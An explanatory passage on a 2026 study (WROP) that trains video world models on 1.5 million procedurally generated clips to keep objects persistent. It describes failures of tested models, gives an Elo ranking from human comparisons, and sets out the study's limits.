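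The largest attempt to teach permanence this way is **WROP**, from September 2026. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs that each generate thousands of variations on one scene. Some scenes hide objects behind screens, in tunnels or in containers, and others involve barriers, falls and collisions. The team used the programs to make 1.5 million training clips and a 300-question exam. Each model sees the first half of a clip and has to produce the rest, which is closer to a search task than to a looking test, which measures surprise.

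The researchers tested 14 video models, and objects in the generated videos still vanished, multiplied or passed through barriers. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth. In another scene, a ball lay under the front cup on a turntable, which then turned 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5 revealed the ball at the front again, under a different cup. Most of Miller's dogs made the same mistake when the beam turned 180 degrees. Seedance, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 all showed a ball passing through a hole half its width.

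Twenty people chose between pairs of results without knowing which model had made them. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The trained model, PWM-WROP, came third.

| Model | How it uses the first half of the clip | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 (tied) | Draws the whole event afresh | 1,723.6 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues from it | 1,679.5 |
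| Seedance 2.5 | Draws the whole event afresh | 1,649.6 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints it frame by frame | 1,518.3 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues from it | 1,457.0 |
| MAGI-1 | Continues from it | 1,248.0 |

Under the Elo formula, PWM-WROP would win about 44% of comparisons with either leader and 78% with Grok Imagine, the next best model that continues the clip. The margins among the top four are uncertain because each model was in only about 50 comparisons. Raters also judged how natural the motion looked and how well it matched a written description, so the ratings don't measure object permanence alone. Models that repaint the clip are at a disadvantage because they can't easily show what happens after it ends.

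PWM-WROP's rating suggests that training on designed examples helps, but the study doesn't show how much, because Zhang and colleagues left the model they adapted, Cosmos3-Nano, out of the ranking. The test questions also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so PWM-WROP was tested on new colours, speeds and arrangements in familiar kinds of scene, which is the easier form of generalisation. Even there its results were uneven, and it ranked first when a moving screen covered stationary objects but only eighth on collisions.
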